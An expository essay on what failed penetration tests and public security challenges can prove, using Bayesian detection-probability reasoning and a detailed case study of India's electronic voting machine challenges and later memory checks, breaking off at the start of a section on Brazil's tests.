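# When adversarial testing counts as evidence that a system is secure

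## What a security test can show, and what its terms decide

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system's security in order to find its weaknesses. The system may be a company's network, a voting machine, a bank card or an AI model. The people who act as attackers are called the red team. The system's owner usually wants a list of faults to repair, but sometimes invites attacks in response to a public claim that the system is unsafe. A successful attack confirms the claim. When the attacks fail, the owner will usually announce that the system is secure, but it is much less clear what the failure shows.

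What a security test can show depends largely on its terms, the rules for who may attack, what they are given, which moves they may make, how long they have, what counts as success and who may publish. In an open, pre-agreed test, the two sides agree on the terms beforehand or the owner publishes them, and the terms allow the moves a real attacker would have. An access-restricted test withholds information, equipment, time or moves that a real attacker could have.

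A threat model defines the "real attacker" by stating which attackers, with which resources and positions, the system should withstand. One for a voting machine might include a voter alone in the booth for two minutes and leave out an engineer at the factory. Owners often say that an attack on the bare device would fail in practice because of compensating controls, which are safeguards outside the device such as seals, guards and procedures.

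Tests also differ in how much of the system the testers can see. Testers with black-box access see only inputs and outputs, while those with grey-box access also see some of the internals. White-box access lets them see everything, including the source code (the program as its programmers wrote it) or, for an AI model, the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's behaviour).

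### Why a break settles more than a failure

One successful attack refutes the claim that a system is secure, but failed attacks don't establish it, because the claim covers every attack and the red team tried only some. *Open Ended Vulnerability Testing for Software Independent Voting Systems* (2007), which proposed a full-access procedure for testing voting machines and came from NIST, the US standards institute, states that vulnerability testing can falsify the assertion that a system is secure but cannot verify it.

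*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) argues that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence". Its example is a circuit in the computer at Dijkstra's university that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing every pair of inputs would require $2^{54}$ multiplications, which would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. Anyone who treats the multiplier as a black box can therefore test only a sample, which may leave out whole classes of critical cases.

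The claim that testing can't show the absence of bugs is slightly too strong, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. If a function has few enough inputs, a tester can try them all, and any test shows how the system handles the inputs it covered. But a tester can rarely list all of an attacker's options, which include malformed data, physical tampering and bribing a technician.

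Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and to reason from its structure. This helps a great deal, but even a mathematical proof has limits. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core of 8,700 lines. Its verifiers wrote 200,000 lines of proof that it keeps secrets separate. Four years later, researchers published Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors guess which code to run next and run it early. The guesses leave small timing differences from which an attacker can infer the secret, and the proof did not cover timing. Böhme's examples suggest that some attacks fall inside a threat model, some fall outside it, and some never occurred to the people who wrote it.

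Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research formalized the asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He considers the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. Nobody can observe that a system belongs to this set, since the bad outcome may simply not have happened yet. One successful attack on a system that has certain measures refutes the claim that those measures are sufficient. But no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary, because that would require showing that a system without it is secure. Herley mentions that he has used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't refute the claim that long passwords are necessary, because a believer in them can always reply that the attack is still to come.

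This applies to critics as well as owners. A red team can disprove an owner's claim that "our seals and checks are enough", but no test can disprove a critic's claim that "no machine without published source code can be secure". Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a claim should make an observable difference, which amounts to describing in advance the evidence that would prove it wrong. Those conditions must be specific. He gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition so elastic that nobody could convincingly argue that it had been met.

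Owners most often ignore all this when they run public contests. In *Crypto-Gram*, his newsletter on cryptography, Schneier (1998) attacked the reasoning that a product must be strong if a company offers a large prize for breaking it and nobody collects. He had three complaints. First, the terms are usually unfair. Working cryptanalysts assume an attacker who knows everything except the secret key, while contest entrants typically get a scrambled file and aren't told the method. Second, nobody controls the analysis, so ten entrants working 100 hours each may all have tried the same thing, or may have had no idea what they were doing. Third, the prize is a poor incentive. At a modest $125 an hour, $10,000 buys two weeks of a competent analyst's time, and the analyst has no guarantee of being paid.

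His best evidence is a contest that an encryption method passed before it was found to be insecure. In the mid-1980s the designers of the method, FEAL, published an encrypted file and offered a prize for recovering the text. Nobody won. Cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, by several methods, and by 1998 they agreed that its design was badly flawed.

Schneier allowed some exceptions. He thought the company RSA's contests to factor large numbers, or to find keys by trying them all, were fair and useful. He thought the same of the competition to choose the AES encryption standard, in which analysts had the complete designs and years to work on them. He also defended a $10,000 prize for the best analysis of Twofish, his own team's AES candidate, because the method was fully specified and in the public domain, and the rules didn't define winning arbitrarily. These criteria are sensible,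 though he had an obvious interest in defending the prize.

### How a failed attack can still be evidence

Schneier compares a security contest to offering $10,000 to whoever breaks into his house and takes a book from the shelf. If nobody takes the book, he concludes, the contest "proved nothing". Maybe no capable burglar heard of the offer, or maybe one got in, looked round and decided to wait for something better to steal. He is right that the result isn't proof, but whether it is evidence that the house is secure depends on how likely someone was to take the book if the house was easy to enter.

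One can put a number on this. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the system has an exploitable flaw. Let $d$ be the detection probability: the chance that this particular test would find such a flaw if one existed. If there is no flaw the attack fails for certain. If there is one, the attack fails with probability $1-d$. By Bayes' rule the probability of a flaw after a failed attack is

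$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}=\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If 50 of 100 such systems are flawed, then $p=0.5$. A test with $d=0.8$ catches 40 of the flawed systems and passes the other 10, along with the 50 sound ones. Since 10 of the 60 systems that pass are flawed, passing lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to about 0.17, which is real evidence. A test with $d=0.05$ catches only two or three, and a system that passes still has a probability of about 0.49 of being flawed. If the flaw lies on a route that the terms forbid, then $d=0$ and the probability stays at 0.5, regardless of the attackers' skill or number.

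A test that finds no flaw multiplies the odds of a flaw by $1-d$. This rule lets us quantify Schneier's worry about ten entrants. Ten independent tests, each with $d=0.05$, lower the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to about 0.37, but ten entrants who all try the same trick amount to one test, which lowers it only to 0.49.

The terms of a test usually forbid some routes of attack and allow others. Suppose that any flaw is equally likely to lie on an allowed or a forbidden route, and that the red team would find a flaw on an allowed route four times in five. The overall chance of finding a flaw, $d$, is then 0.4, and if the test finds nothing, the probability that the system has a flaw falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Five-sixths of that remaining probability comes from flaws on forbidden routes.

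Search planners have used the same arithmetic on the sea floor, and one of their cases shows how badly people can misjudge $d$. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), Stone, Keller and colleagues describe how they revised a probability map of the Atlantic after each failed search for an airliner that crashed in June 2009. They multiplied the probability that the wreck lay at each position by the chance that the search would have missed it there, then rescaled the whole map. In one failed search, ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders. The statistician A. H. Welsh noted in his *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the ships had apparently passed over the crash site. They heard nothing because the beacons had failed, so a search that had seemed very likely to detect the wreck had a detection probability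 of roughly zero at the crash site.

The *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) agrees that the calculation should have included both the possibility that the beacons were dead and the possibility that they were working but the ships missed them. The equivalent for a security test is to average over one's uncertainty about the test itself. An owner who reports that a red team was "given every opportunity" is making a claim about $d$ that somebody has to check.

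The formula also needs a starting value, and people will disagree about it. If a sceptic starts at 0.9 and a manufacturer at 0.1, and both accept that $d$ was 0.8, the same test leaves the sceptic at about 0.64 and the manufacturer at about 0.02. This disagreement is a nuisance but not a defect of the method, since both values fall a long way when $d$ is 0.8 and barely change when $d$ is 0.05.

A more awkward objection is Böhme's argument that we must assume any sufficiently large piece of software has exploitable flaws. That sets $p$ to 1, and the formula then gives 1 whatever the test was like. But a test can still help answer a narrower, open question, such as whether an outsider with a month and ordinary laboratory equipment could find and use a flaw. Certification schemes for smart cards use graded claims of this kind.

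### Why counting failures does not work

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who were reporting no deaths that a series without deaths does not show the risk is zero. They used a shortcut well known in medicine, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in $n$ operations, and $n$ is above about 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is close to $3/n$. This limit is the rate $r$ at which $n$ operations in a row would have a 5% chance of being free of the complication. Solving $(1-r)^n=0.05$ gives $r\approx 3/n$. Three hundred operations without the complication are thus compatible with a rate of one in a hundred.

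If thousands of people attack a system and nobody gets in, the rule can't show that the chance of a break is tiny. It assumes that the trials are independent random draws and that future cases will come from the same source. That is roughly true of patients, but attackers choose what to try.

If Dijkstra's multiplier gave a wrong answer for exactly one pair of numbers, testing three million random pairs without an error would bound the failure rate near one in a million. The bound would be correct, since the true rate is one in $2^{54}$, and an ordinary user could rely on the machine for life. But the rule bounds only how often failures happen by accident, and an attacker who knows the bad pair can enter it deliberately and get a wrong answer every time.

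Anyone using the rule must still choose a starting probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has not yet occurred, supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, and a cautious-looking 95% bound may backfire when used in later decisions. The paper recommends using all the available information openly. For a security test, that means considering how the attackers worked as well as how many there were.

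### Seven terms that decide what a failure means

The terms of a test determine both $d$ and what the result means. Seven terms matter most: the claim under test, the attacker assumed, the information and equipment supplied, the moves permitted, the time and skill available, the criterion of success and who judges it, and publication.

The first thing to settle is which claim the test is meant to support. "Nobody can alter a vote on this machine", "nobody can alter a vote without leaving traces" and "nobody can change the result of an election, given our seals, guards and audits" are different claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another. If the owner's claim depends on compensating controls such as seals, the red team has to be free to attack those too, because otherwise the claim relies on controls that nobody tested.

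A test's terms also decide which attackers it covers. A test that allows only attacks by members of the public cannot support a claim that the system is secure against the manufacturer's employees, who start from a quite different position. The voting-machine paper from NIST includes collusion with vendor insiders among the things testers should consider.

Information has a large effect on $d$. Schneier lists half a dozen secret designs, including the ciphers for DVDs and Firewire connections, that analysts broke within months of disclosure. Some had been in wide use for many years with the same flaws, but analysts had no description to read. They could have reverse-engineered one, but the work is tedious and most academic analysts don't bother. Equipment affects $d$ in a similar way. A team that may look at a device but not take it apart will find only the flaws that show from outside.

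Of a test's terms, the list of permitted moves can most easily reduce $d$ to zero, as the arithmetic above showed. It is also the easiest to restrict without anyone noticing, because a list of allowed attacks looks generous even when it omits some. One of Schneier's imaginary burglars never enters the house but forges the title deed to put the property in his own name, an attack that no rule about picking locks would cover.

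For time and skill there is a rough model. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which would surface on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with ten million hours finds far more, and yet has probably not found the attacker's bug, since different testers find different bugs. (Anderson gives the defender 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of having found that one. The rates he states actually yield 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes his point stronger.)

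The same figures give a detection probability. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, as Anderson supposes at one point, there are 10,000 of them. Three testers working for three weeks put in about 360 hours, and their chance of finding even one of these bugs is around 0.4%, so the product would pass the test almost every time. The figures are invented, and good testers with the source code look where flaws are likely rather than at random, so their $d$ should be much higher. But the owner has to be able to justify a higher value from the actual team's skill and access.

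The criterion of success decides which findings count. In cryptanalysis, Schneier notes, a result can be anything from a complete break to a theoretical weakness that shows the design is not as good as advertised. A contest that pays only for a complete break will report "no winner" even if entrants find other serious weaknesses. NIST, by contrast, did not require testers to carry out the whole attack if their examination showed that it would probably work. It also matters who pays the people applying the criterion. Anderson observed that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products, the vendor pays the commercial laboratory that does the evaluation.

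How much the public can learn from a test depends partly on whether its findings are published. Suppose the red team would find a flaw with probability 0.8, but the owner controls the report and would disclose a flaw only one time in four. For the public, the detection probability $d$ is then 0.2, and silence after the test lowers the probability of a flaw only from 0.5 to 0.44. The $d$ that an outsider should use is the chance that the flaw lies on a permitted route, times the chance that the team finds it in the time available, times the chance that the judge accepts the finding, times the chance that anyone outside hears of it. Even if each of these is 70%, $d$ is only 0.24, and silence lowers the outsider's probability of a flaw from 0.5 to 0.43.

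If the two sides don't agree on these terms before the test, either can explain away an unwelcome result afterwards. The owner can call any successful attack unrealistic because it needed a screwdriver, an accomplice, or more time than anybody would have, and the attackers can blame any failure on a tool they were not given. Agreeing beforehand prevents this. It also does what Herley asks for, since the owner has to say which observation would count against the claim before anyone knows whether it will occur. However, the agreed terms can still be bad. The FEAL contest had clear rules published in advance, but its outcome was worthless as evidence that FEAL was sound.

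### The case for restrictions

Owners have four serious reasons for restricting a test, so not every restriction is a trick. A fair reading of the test has to take those reasons into account.

The most important reason for limiting testers is realism. Real attackers face limits, and a team with the source code, a spare machine and six weeks in a laboratory may find attacks that nobody could carry out in a polling station while officials watch. Their success can therefore overstate the danger. But owners seldom mention that generous terms also make a failed attack more informative. If testers have more access or time than a real attacker would, their failure is strong evidence that the system is secure, while their success needs further argument. If they have less, a success is strong evidence that the system is insecure, but a failure means little. An owner who wants to cite a failed attack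 as evidence of security should want generous terms.

Restricting a test to make it realistic is sound when the restriction matches a limit that attackers face. NIST accepted leaving out internet attacks on a voting machine that never connects to the internet, provided that it also never connects to another machine that might have been online. Limits on skill are harder to defend. In the same paper, NIST warns that difficulty alone should not rule out a vulnerability, because most attacks become public, along with the scripts that automate them. Less skilled attackers can then use a method that only an expert could have found.

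Safety is a second reason to restrict testing and publication. An attack on a live service can take it offline or expose the records of people who never agreed to take part, and attackers may use a published exploit before the flaw is fixed. The owner can often supply a copy of the system for testing instead. The two sides can also agree to delay publication, which preserves much more evidence than banning it.

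Owners also cite secrecy, sometimes for commercial reasons and sometimes because they believe that showing the design to attackers helps them. Cryptographers mostly reject the second argument. Anderson recalls in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that their standard practice since the nineteenth century has been to assume that the opponent knows the whole design and lacks only the key, though he adds that not everyone accepts open design even now. A secret design may well delay an attacker, and an owner can reasonably count the delay as a benefit. But if the owner also keeps the design from the testers, their failure to break the system is not evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who has obtained the design, say by taking a stolen machine apart or hiring a former employee.

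The remaining reason, and probably the most common, is that testing takes time and money. In *Security Testing of Voting Systems*, an early NIST draft, Ketcham (2005) accepts that testing every combination of inputs and vulnerabilities often takes too long, and proposes choosing test cases that cover the possibilities as well as they can. Since every real test is incomplete, an honest report says where testing stopped. NIST asked testers to list the attacks they thought of but did not try, with the reason for each. A reader can then see on which routes $d$ was zero.

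## India's 2017 voting machine challenge

In 2009 and again in 2017, the Election Commission of India, the independent body that runs the country's national and state elections, invited people to show that they could rig its electronic voting machines. Nobody succeeded, and the Commission took both results as confirmation that the machines are tamper-proof. Both were access-restricted tests, and the main restriction was that nobody could alter the hardware. The Commission had a serious argument for that rule, and much of the dispute is about whether that argument is sound.

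### The machine and the dispute

An Indian voting machine consists of two boxes joined by a five-metre cable. The voter presses the button next to a candidate's name and party symbol on the ballot unit. A poll worker sits at the control unit, which allows one vote at a time and stores the votes. On counting day an official breaks a seal, presses another button and copies the totals from the display. The machine runs on a battery and does not connect to a network. Two state-owned companies, Bharat Electronics Limited (BEL) and the Electronics Corporation of India Limited (ECIL), make it. *Security Analysis of India's Electronic Voting Machines* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2010) put the price of a set at about $200, when many American machines cost several thousand.

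The program is stored on a one-time programmable chip, which nobody can rewrite after the factory programs it. Indian officials call the chip's contents the burnt memory. In 2013 the Election Commission of India began to add a printer, known as the VVPAT (voter-verifiable paper audit trail), which shows each voter a paper slip recording the vote. Few places had one at first. The Commission's 2017 status paper, *Electronic Voting Machines in India*, lists printers in only 30 of Uttar Pradesh's 403 assembly constituencies, so most of the state had no paper record to check the machines against.

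Five states, including Uttar Pradesh, announced election results in March 2017. The Bahujan Samaj Party and the Aam Aadmi Party were the first to question the voting machines, and on 10 April a group of thirteen parties took their concerns to the Election Commission. The Commission replied that it had asked for evidence and received none. On 20 May it announced a challenge.

### The terms

Nasim Zaidi, then chief election commissioner, set out the terms at a press conference, which Bhatnagar (2017) reported in detail in *Election Commission Says EVM Hackathon to Begin From June 3*. Only recognised parties that had fought the five elections could enter. This rule admitted seven national and 49 state parties, according to Udayavani's *EC invites all recognised parties for EVM challenge*, and excluded smaller parties, independent candidates and all foreign experts. Each party could send three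 people, who could choose up to four machines from four polling stations and would have four hours with them. They could not choose a machine that was the subject of an election petition or that a court had ordered sealed, though these were presumably the machines somebody had a specific complaint about. Business Standard reported that they also could not take a machine home and prove their point later.

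Entrants could attempt either of two tasks. The first was to change the result stored in a control unit after the poll. The second was to show that somebody could have tampered with a machine before or during the poll. In both tasks they could press any combination of buttons on the two units, or use an outside wireless device such as a Bluetooth transmitter. They could also open the machine and look inside, but only in the second task. The Commission said in its closing statement, published as Business Standard's *EVM Challenge Concludes* (2017), that it allowed this because parties may look inside a machine at the routine check before an election.

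An entrant had to say beforehand which buttons they would press, then press them with a specially designed tool in full view of the Commission and its cameras. The attempt failed if the displayed result still matched the declared result, if the entrant broke a guideline or withdrew, or if the machine stopped working.

Declaring the key presses and filming them is sensible because it prevents later arguments about what happened. Counting a disabled machine as a failed attempt is more doubtful, since an attacker could do harm by disabling machines in an opponent's strongholds without changing any stored votes. However, the Commission was testing a claim about altered results and said so in advance.

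The list of permitted moves is a bigger problem. Zaidi said at the same press conference that the machine has no radio receiver and that the control unit doesn't register extra key presses on the ballot unit. If he was right, a wireless device could never have affected an unaltered machine, and pressing extra keys, one of the main ways to use the buttons, couldn't have worked either. The Commission had permitted the attacks it was surest would fail. It had prohibited changing the motherboard, which the critic Arvind Kejriwal, chief minister of Delhi and an engineering graduate, had said he could do in 90 seconds.

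### What happened on 3 June

Only two parties, the Nationalist Congress Party (NCP) and the Communist Party of India (Marxist), had registered by the deadline. Business Standard printed the Commission's own account of the day, and the parties may well remember it differently.

The Communists said they only wanted to understand the process, not attack anything. The Commission's engineers gave them a demonstration and answered technical questions, and the Commission reported that they then expressed complete satisfaction. The NCP team also declined the challenge but offered to take part in an "academic exercise". The party had asked for the machines' memory and battery numbers four days in advance. The Commission had refused because reading them would have meant breaking the seals without a party representative present. It told the team to choose a machine, open it and read the numbers on the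 spot.

The team handed over a letter saying it could not take part without the numbers. It also objected that the Commission had changed the selection procedure at the last minute by asking it to pick from a list of 14 machines. The Commission said it had fetched those 14 from strongrooms because neither party had named any. The NCP's doubts turned out to come from municipal elections in Maharashtra, which a separate state commission runs with its own machines. The team left without attempting the challenge.

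So nobody attacked a machine, and an attack that nobody makes has a detection probability $d$ of zero. The Commission nevertheless thanked everyone for "reaffirming their faith and confidence in the EVMs whether by participation or otherwise".

The parties' absence is weak evidence that none of them knew a sequence of key presses that changed the result, since a party that knew one would have had an excellent reason to come and use it on camera. Their absence is no evidence about the motherboard, because a party that believed Kejriwal had no reason to attend.

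The Commission's closing statement also quoted the Uttarakhand High Court, which had said in a judgment the day before that the machines "are not hackable". The court said this was evident, at first sight, from the Commission's press release, so the judgment is not separate support for the press release.

### The argument from custody

Zaidi defended the ban on altered hardware by arguing that a machine with a different internal circuit is "simply a different machine", a lookalike, and that the Commission cannot guarantee that a lookalike will give correct results. He added that the Commission's administrative safeguards completely ruled out getting such a machine into an election. By his reasoning, a test that allowed entrants to change the circuits would test something that never happens.

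The Indian Express' *Amid Mamata's tampering charge, what happens to EVMs, postal ballots* describes the current rules for these safeguards, which come from a 2023 manual. Officials distribute the machines at random in front of party representatives, so that nobody can plan far ahead where each machine will go. After the poll, they seal the machines and escort them to a strongroom, and candidates' agents usually follow the vehicles. The strongroom has one door with two locks, and a different official holds the key to each. Every other opening is sealed with bricks or concrete. Armed police guard the room day and night under cameras. Candidates get 24 hours' notice so that they can post their own watchers.

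Zaidi also cited technical safeguards. Every chip carries an identification number and the maker's digital signature. Machines built since 2013 stop working if opened and test themselves when switched on. Dishonest engineers at the factory would also have difficulty rigging a machine for a party, because they could not know which button its candidate would have in a future election.

The first step of this argument is true but does nothing to protect an election. Voters use the machine they are given, and if someone has swapped its circuits, it will still count their votes, whether or not the Commission considers it an official machine. The election's security depends on whether anyone could make the swap and whether anyone would notice.

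The conclusion therefore depends on the second step, a claim about compensating controls that nobody tested on 3 June. The Commission's terms required entrants to change the result in "exactly the same scenario" in which the machines stay within its safeguards, so entrants had to assume the secure custody that critics doubted. (A desk assessment of Georgia's touchscreens relied on the same assumption.) Even if a dozen skilled teams had taken part and failed, they would have shown only that an unaltered machine withstands button presses and radio signals. That would be useful evidence, but well short of what is needed to call the machines "tamper-proof".

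An older case in the Bombay High Court has the same gap. Witnesses who claimed expertise in electronics admitted that nobody could tamper with the machines without knowing all about them and having free access to them. The Election Commission of India's status paper lists this as a point in the machines' favour, but an insider can have both that knowledge and that access.

Crooked engineers wouldn't need to know the order of the candidates if an accomplice could signal to the machine on polling day which button to favour. A committee that advised the Commission in 2006 had considered this possibility, in which a "secret knock" of key presses would activate a hidden program. It had recommended a time-stamped log of every press so that the knock would leave a trace.

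Custody of the machines may still be very good. To change a state election, someone would have to alter many machines, get past guards, cameras and rival parties' watchers, and keep everyone involved quiet. That seems hard, and it is probably the strongest reason to doubt that anyone has done it. But this argument depends on how well people and buildings protect the machines, which the Commission could have tested directly. It could have slipped a few altered machines into the routine checks, without telling the engineers or the party representatives, and counted how many they caught. It could also have hired a red team to try to reach the machines in a warehouse.

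Twenty-seven engineers and scientists, most of them from India's leading technical institutes, had raised the problem while they still expected the challenge to begin on 1 May. The Wire reported that they asked the Commission to allow any action an insider or a criminal might take, and to explain, for any access it refused, why an insider would not have it. They wanted entrants to be able to choose their own instruments, tamper physically with the machines, and see the design documents and earlier test results for every generation in use. They also asked the Commission to arrange a longer study by computer security specialists and to publish every team's results. Poorvi Vora, a computer scientist in the group, argued separately that the experts should choose the laboratory and have a reasonable amount of time.

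The group conceded that the Indian machine has no wireless hardware, so attacks on foreign machines would not simply carry over, though someone with physical access could fit a receiver. It also warned that a failed attack would not guarantee the security of future elections, even under the group's own generous terms, because a designer can make a device that detects when someone is testing it. Its preferred remedy was to print a paper record of every vote and regularly compare a random sample of those records with the machines' totals.

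### The 2009 challenge and the stolen machine

The engineers were asking for what the Commission had refused in August 2009, when, by their account, it did not allow physical tampering. That month it had put 100 machines from ten states in its Delhi office and invited parties, litigants and other critics to prove their allegations in front of its experts and the manufacturers' engineers. The Commission later wrote, in a statement quoted by The Wire, that the participants "either failed or chose not to demonstrate". These are different outcomes, and it did not say how many participants fell into each group. In its status paper, the Commission called the event an open challenge and left out this distinction, writing that none of the participants could prove that the machines could be tampered with.

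The next year a different group, Wolchok and colleagues, got a machine without the Commission's permission. The group included the Hyderabad engineer Hari Prasad, J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and the Dutch security expert Rop Gonggrijp. An anonymous source gave them an ECIL machine made in 2003 that had been used in national elections. They took it apart, worked out how it functioned and built equipment to attack it.

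In 2010, researchers demonstrated two attacks on India's voting machines. In the first, someone with brief access replaces a part of the machine with a lookalike that misreports the votes. In the second, someone attaches a small portable device to the memory that stores the votes, and reads or rewrites them before the count, which can take place weeks after the poll. The second attack was technically straightforward because the machine didn't use even basic cryptography to protect the stored votes.

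Both attacks bypass the unalterable program, the feature officials praised most. An attacker who can't rewrite the chip can still change what happens to the votes elsewhere in the machine. The machine's simplicity, an advantage against software attacks, made this easier because a competent engineer can imitate its few cheap, common parts.

Two official committees had reviewed the design before, in 1990 and 2006. According to Wolchok and colleagues, neither saw the source code, both relied on presentations, demonstrations and visits that the manufacturers arranged, and no member appears to have had a background in computer security. The 1990 committee considered two attacks on the hardware, replacing the whole system with a fake and inserting a device on the cable, but decided that inspection would catch both. It certified the machine as tamper-proof "in the intended environment", a condition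 that made the claim depend on secure custody of the machines.

The 2010 study also has limits. The team had one machine of one generation, and the Commission has since introduced the paper slips and machines that shut down when opened. The study showed that an attack was possible, not that anyone had carried one out. The team noted that there had apparently never been a prosecution for fraud involving the machines, but added that in October 2009 representatives of a regional party had offered to pay Prasad for technical help in fixing elections, which he refused.

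The Commission replied that activists had stolen the machine from a warehouse in Mumbai and altered it, so it was no longer the machine the Commission used. In August 2010 police arrested Prasad over the alleged theft.

This reply weakens the Commission's case. If the machine came out of a government warehouse, then custody had failed at least once, which the Commission had said could not happen. The failure was limited, because an attacker who wants to change an election has to get altered parts back into machines that voters will use, and nobody has shown that the team's source could have done that. But an attacker needs only one machine to develop the method, and India had nearly 1.4 million in 2009. Prasad's arrest also meant that any Indian engineer thinking of repeating the study had to consider the risk of arrest, which made it less likely that anyone outside the Commission would find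 a flaw in the newer models.

### Checking the burnt memory

By the 2019 general election, the Commission had put printers everywhere, and the Supreme Court had directed officials to compare the slips with the electronic count at five polling stations in each assembly constituency, according to Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi's *EVM VVPAT*. Petitioners then asked the Court to extend the comparison to every machine. The Court declined on 26 April 2024, but it gave candidates who finish second or third a new right to request a check of the burnt memory in 5% of the machines. The Association for Democratic Reforms, a campaign group involved in the case, quotes the purpose of the check as looking "for any tampering or modification". Engineers from the manufacturers carry it out. Candidates must apply within seven days and pay for the check, but they get the money back if it finds tampering, LiveLaw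 (2024) reported.

In principle, this is a much better test than the one in 2017, because it covers machines that voters used in the disputed election and the person with the most reason to be suspicious can demand it. Eleven candidates had applied by June, according to JURIST's *India election commission receives 11 applications to verify memory of election machines* (2024).

*EC releases SOPs for EVMs* (Rajesh Kumar, 2024) described the Commission's procedure that July. The candidate could choose machines from any polling station, connect the units in any combination and cast up to 1,400 votes in a mock poll. If the totals matched the paper slips, the Commission would conclude that nobody had tampered with the machine. This was a black-box test, because it did not involve reading the memory. Such a test shows that the machine counts correctly while people are watching it, but an altered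 machine that misbehaves only on polling day or after a particular signal would pass.

Sarv Mitter, a defeated candidate from Rania in Haryana, objected to a check of the voting machines there. By his account in Newslaundry's *‘Don’t delete EVM data’* (2025), he told officials to stop after they erased the first machine's data, which meant nobody could recount the real votes. He said party agents already watch a mock poll before every election, and he saw no reason to pay for another. The Supreme Court of India's *Office Report of Fresh Case* (2025) records that he petitioned the court to order a policy for checking the original memory of all the components.

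In February 2025, Supreme Court judges asked the Election Commission's lawyer, "Why do you erase the data?", Scroll reported. They had intended only for an engineer to examine the machine after the count and certify that nobody had tampered with it. The Commission answered that opening a machine to reach the chip would make it unusable, according to *EVMs Cannot Be Opened For Checking, ECI Tells Apex Court* (Thomas, 2025).

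On 7 May the Court accepted a compromise (The Week, *SC accepts EC proposal on engineers certifying burnt memory EVMs during disputes*, 2025). The Commission would not erase the data on machines that a candidate had asked to have checked, and engineers from BEL and ECIL would certify that they were satisfied the burnt memory was intact. The revised procedure of June 2025 offers candidates a mock poll or a "diagnostic check". It is hard to see what the certificate can be based on, because if nobody can access the chip, the engineers presumably have to rely on the machine's own output through its ordinary connections. The engineers also work for the companies that wrote the program.

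Most of the known results come from Maharashtra, where officials checked 31 sets of machines from ten constituencies in July 2025. The Election Commission of India's *EVMs Are Tamper Proof* (2025) reports that every machine passed its diagnostic test and that there was no mismatch with the paper slips "in all cases". But the Commission's own list shows that only 24 of the 31 sets went through a mock poll, so the other seven had no mock-poll slips to compare. Two of those seven came from Khadakwasla, where the candidate, Sachin Dodke, had expected officials to count the paper slips. The process stopped when he objected, and an official then called it "deemed completed", according to The Week's *Maharashtra polls In EVM checking-reverification process losing candidate seeks VVPAT count* (2025).

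The 5% sample is less of a weakness than critics tend to suppose. In a constituency that uses 400 sets, a candidate can have 20 checked. If someone had altered 40 of the 400, a random 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. With ten altered sets, the figure is about 40%, and a candidate who knows which polling stations look odd can do better than random. But these are only the chances of picking an altered set, and the engineers must then recognise the alteration. If neither a diagnostic check nor a mock poll can detect it, $d$ is zero even if the engineers examine all 400.

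In April 2026, the two sides disagreed about what a check of voting machines in Chandivali, a Mumbai constituency, involved. Navin Kumar's *Bombay High Court orders inspection of EVM-VVPAT machines in Chandivali* reports that Naseem Khan, who had lost there in 2024, paid 944,000 rupees for 20 sets, or 47,200 rupees a set. The High Court had dismissed his petition against the result but allowed the check, according to ETV Bharat's *In A First, Bombay HC Asks BHEL To Test 2024 Maharashtra Poll* (2026). Khan stopped it on the first day. He complained in Hindustan Times' *EC flouting SC guidelines on EVM inspection, says Naseem Khan* that the engineers were merely showing how the units connect to each other. The state's chief electoral officer replied that Khan had picked the wrong option, because a diagnostic check only connects the units to verify that they are ready for polling. He offered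 a mock poll instead, subject to the Commission's approval. If his description is right, it is hard to see how a diagnostic check could answer the Supreme Court's question about tampering.

Before Khan's check, Maharashtra officials had completed the process for 17 candidates between February and August 2025, according to NewKerala's *Maharashtra CEO Clarifies EVM Verification Process in Chandivali Assembly Seat* (2026). The Tribune reported that no losing candidate in any of Bihar's 243 constituencies applied for a check after the state voted in November 2025. The candidates may have trusted the machines, or they may have thought the check was a waste of money.

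Voting machines also have to survive if they are to be checked after an election. In June 2026, a fire in a government building in Kolkata destroyed about 4,000 machines that ten constituencies had used in that year's West Bengal election, so nobody can now check them, whatever caused the fire. Mint's *‘An accident or calculated attempt to make crucial evidence vanish’* reported that, according to a state minister, it did not look like a normal fire and the authorities were examining whether it was sabotage. Investigators were also considering an electrical fault.

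The Commission's public case has changed little. In August 2026 the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, again stressed that public-sector companies make the machines and that they have no internet, Bluetooth or Wi-Fi connection, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Indian EVMs Not Connected to Internet, Bluetooth or Wi-Fi* (2026). This is a good answer to fears of a remote attack, but it doesn't address an attacker who can get into the warehouse. On 5 October Priyank Kharge, the home minister of Karnataka, objected that the Commission looks to political parties to find the flaws. He argued in Webindia123's *EVM security cannot be settled in Keshav Kunj* (2026) that parties don't have the expertise to fully assess a voting system, and he called for an independent audit.

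## Brazil's public tests of its voting machine

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs the country's elections, has held eight public tests of its voting machine since 2009. Attackers can now read the source code and fit their own electronics inside the machine, neither of which India's 2017 challenge allowed. In 2012 and 2017, teams that included the computer scientist Diego Aranha broke protections that ballot secrecy and software integrity depended on. No later team has got as far. This may be because the machine has become more secure or because the later tests were less likely to find its flaws.

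### How the court runs a test

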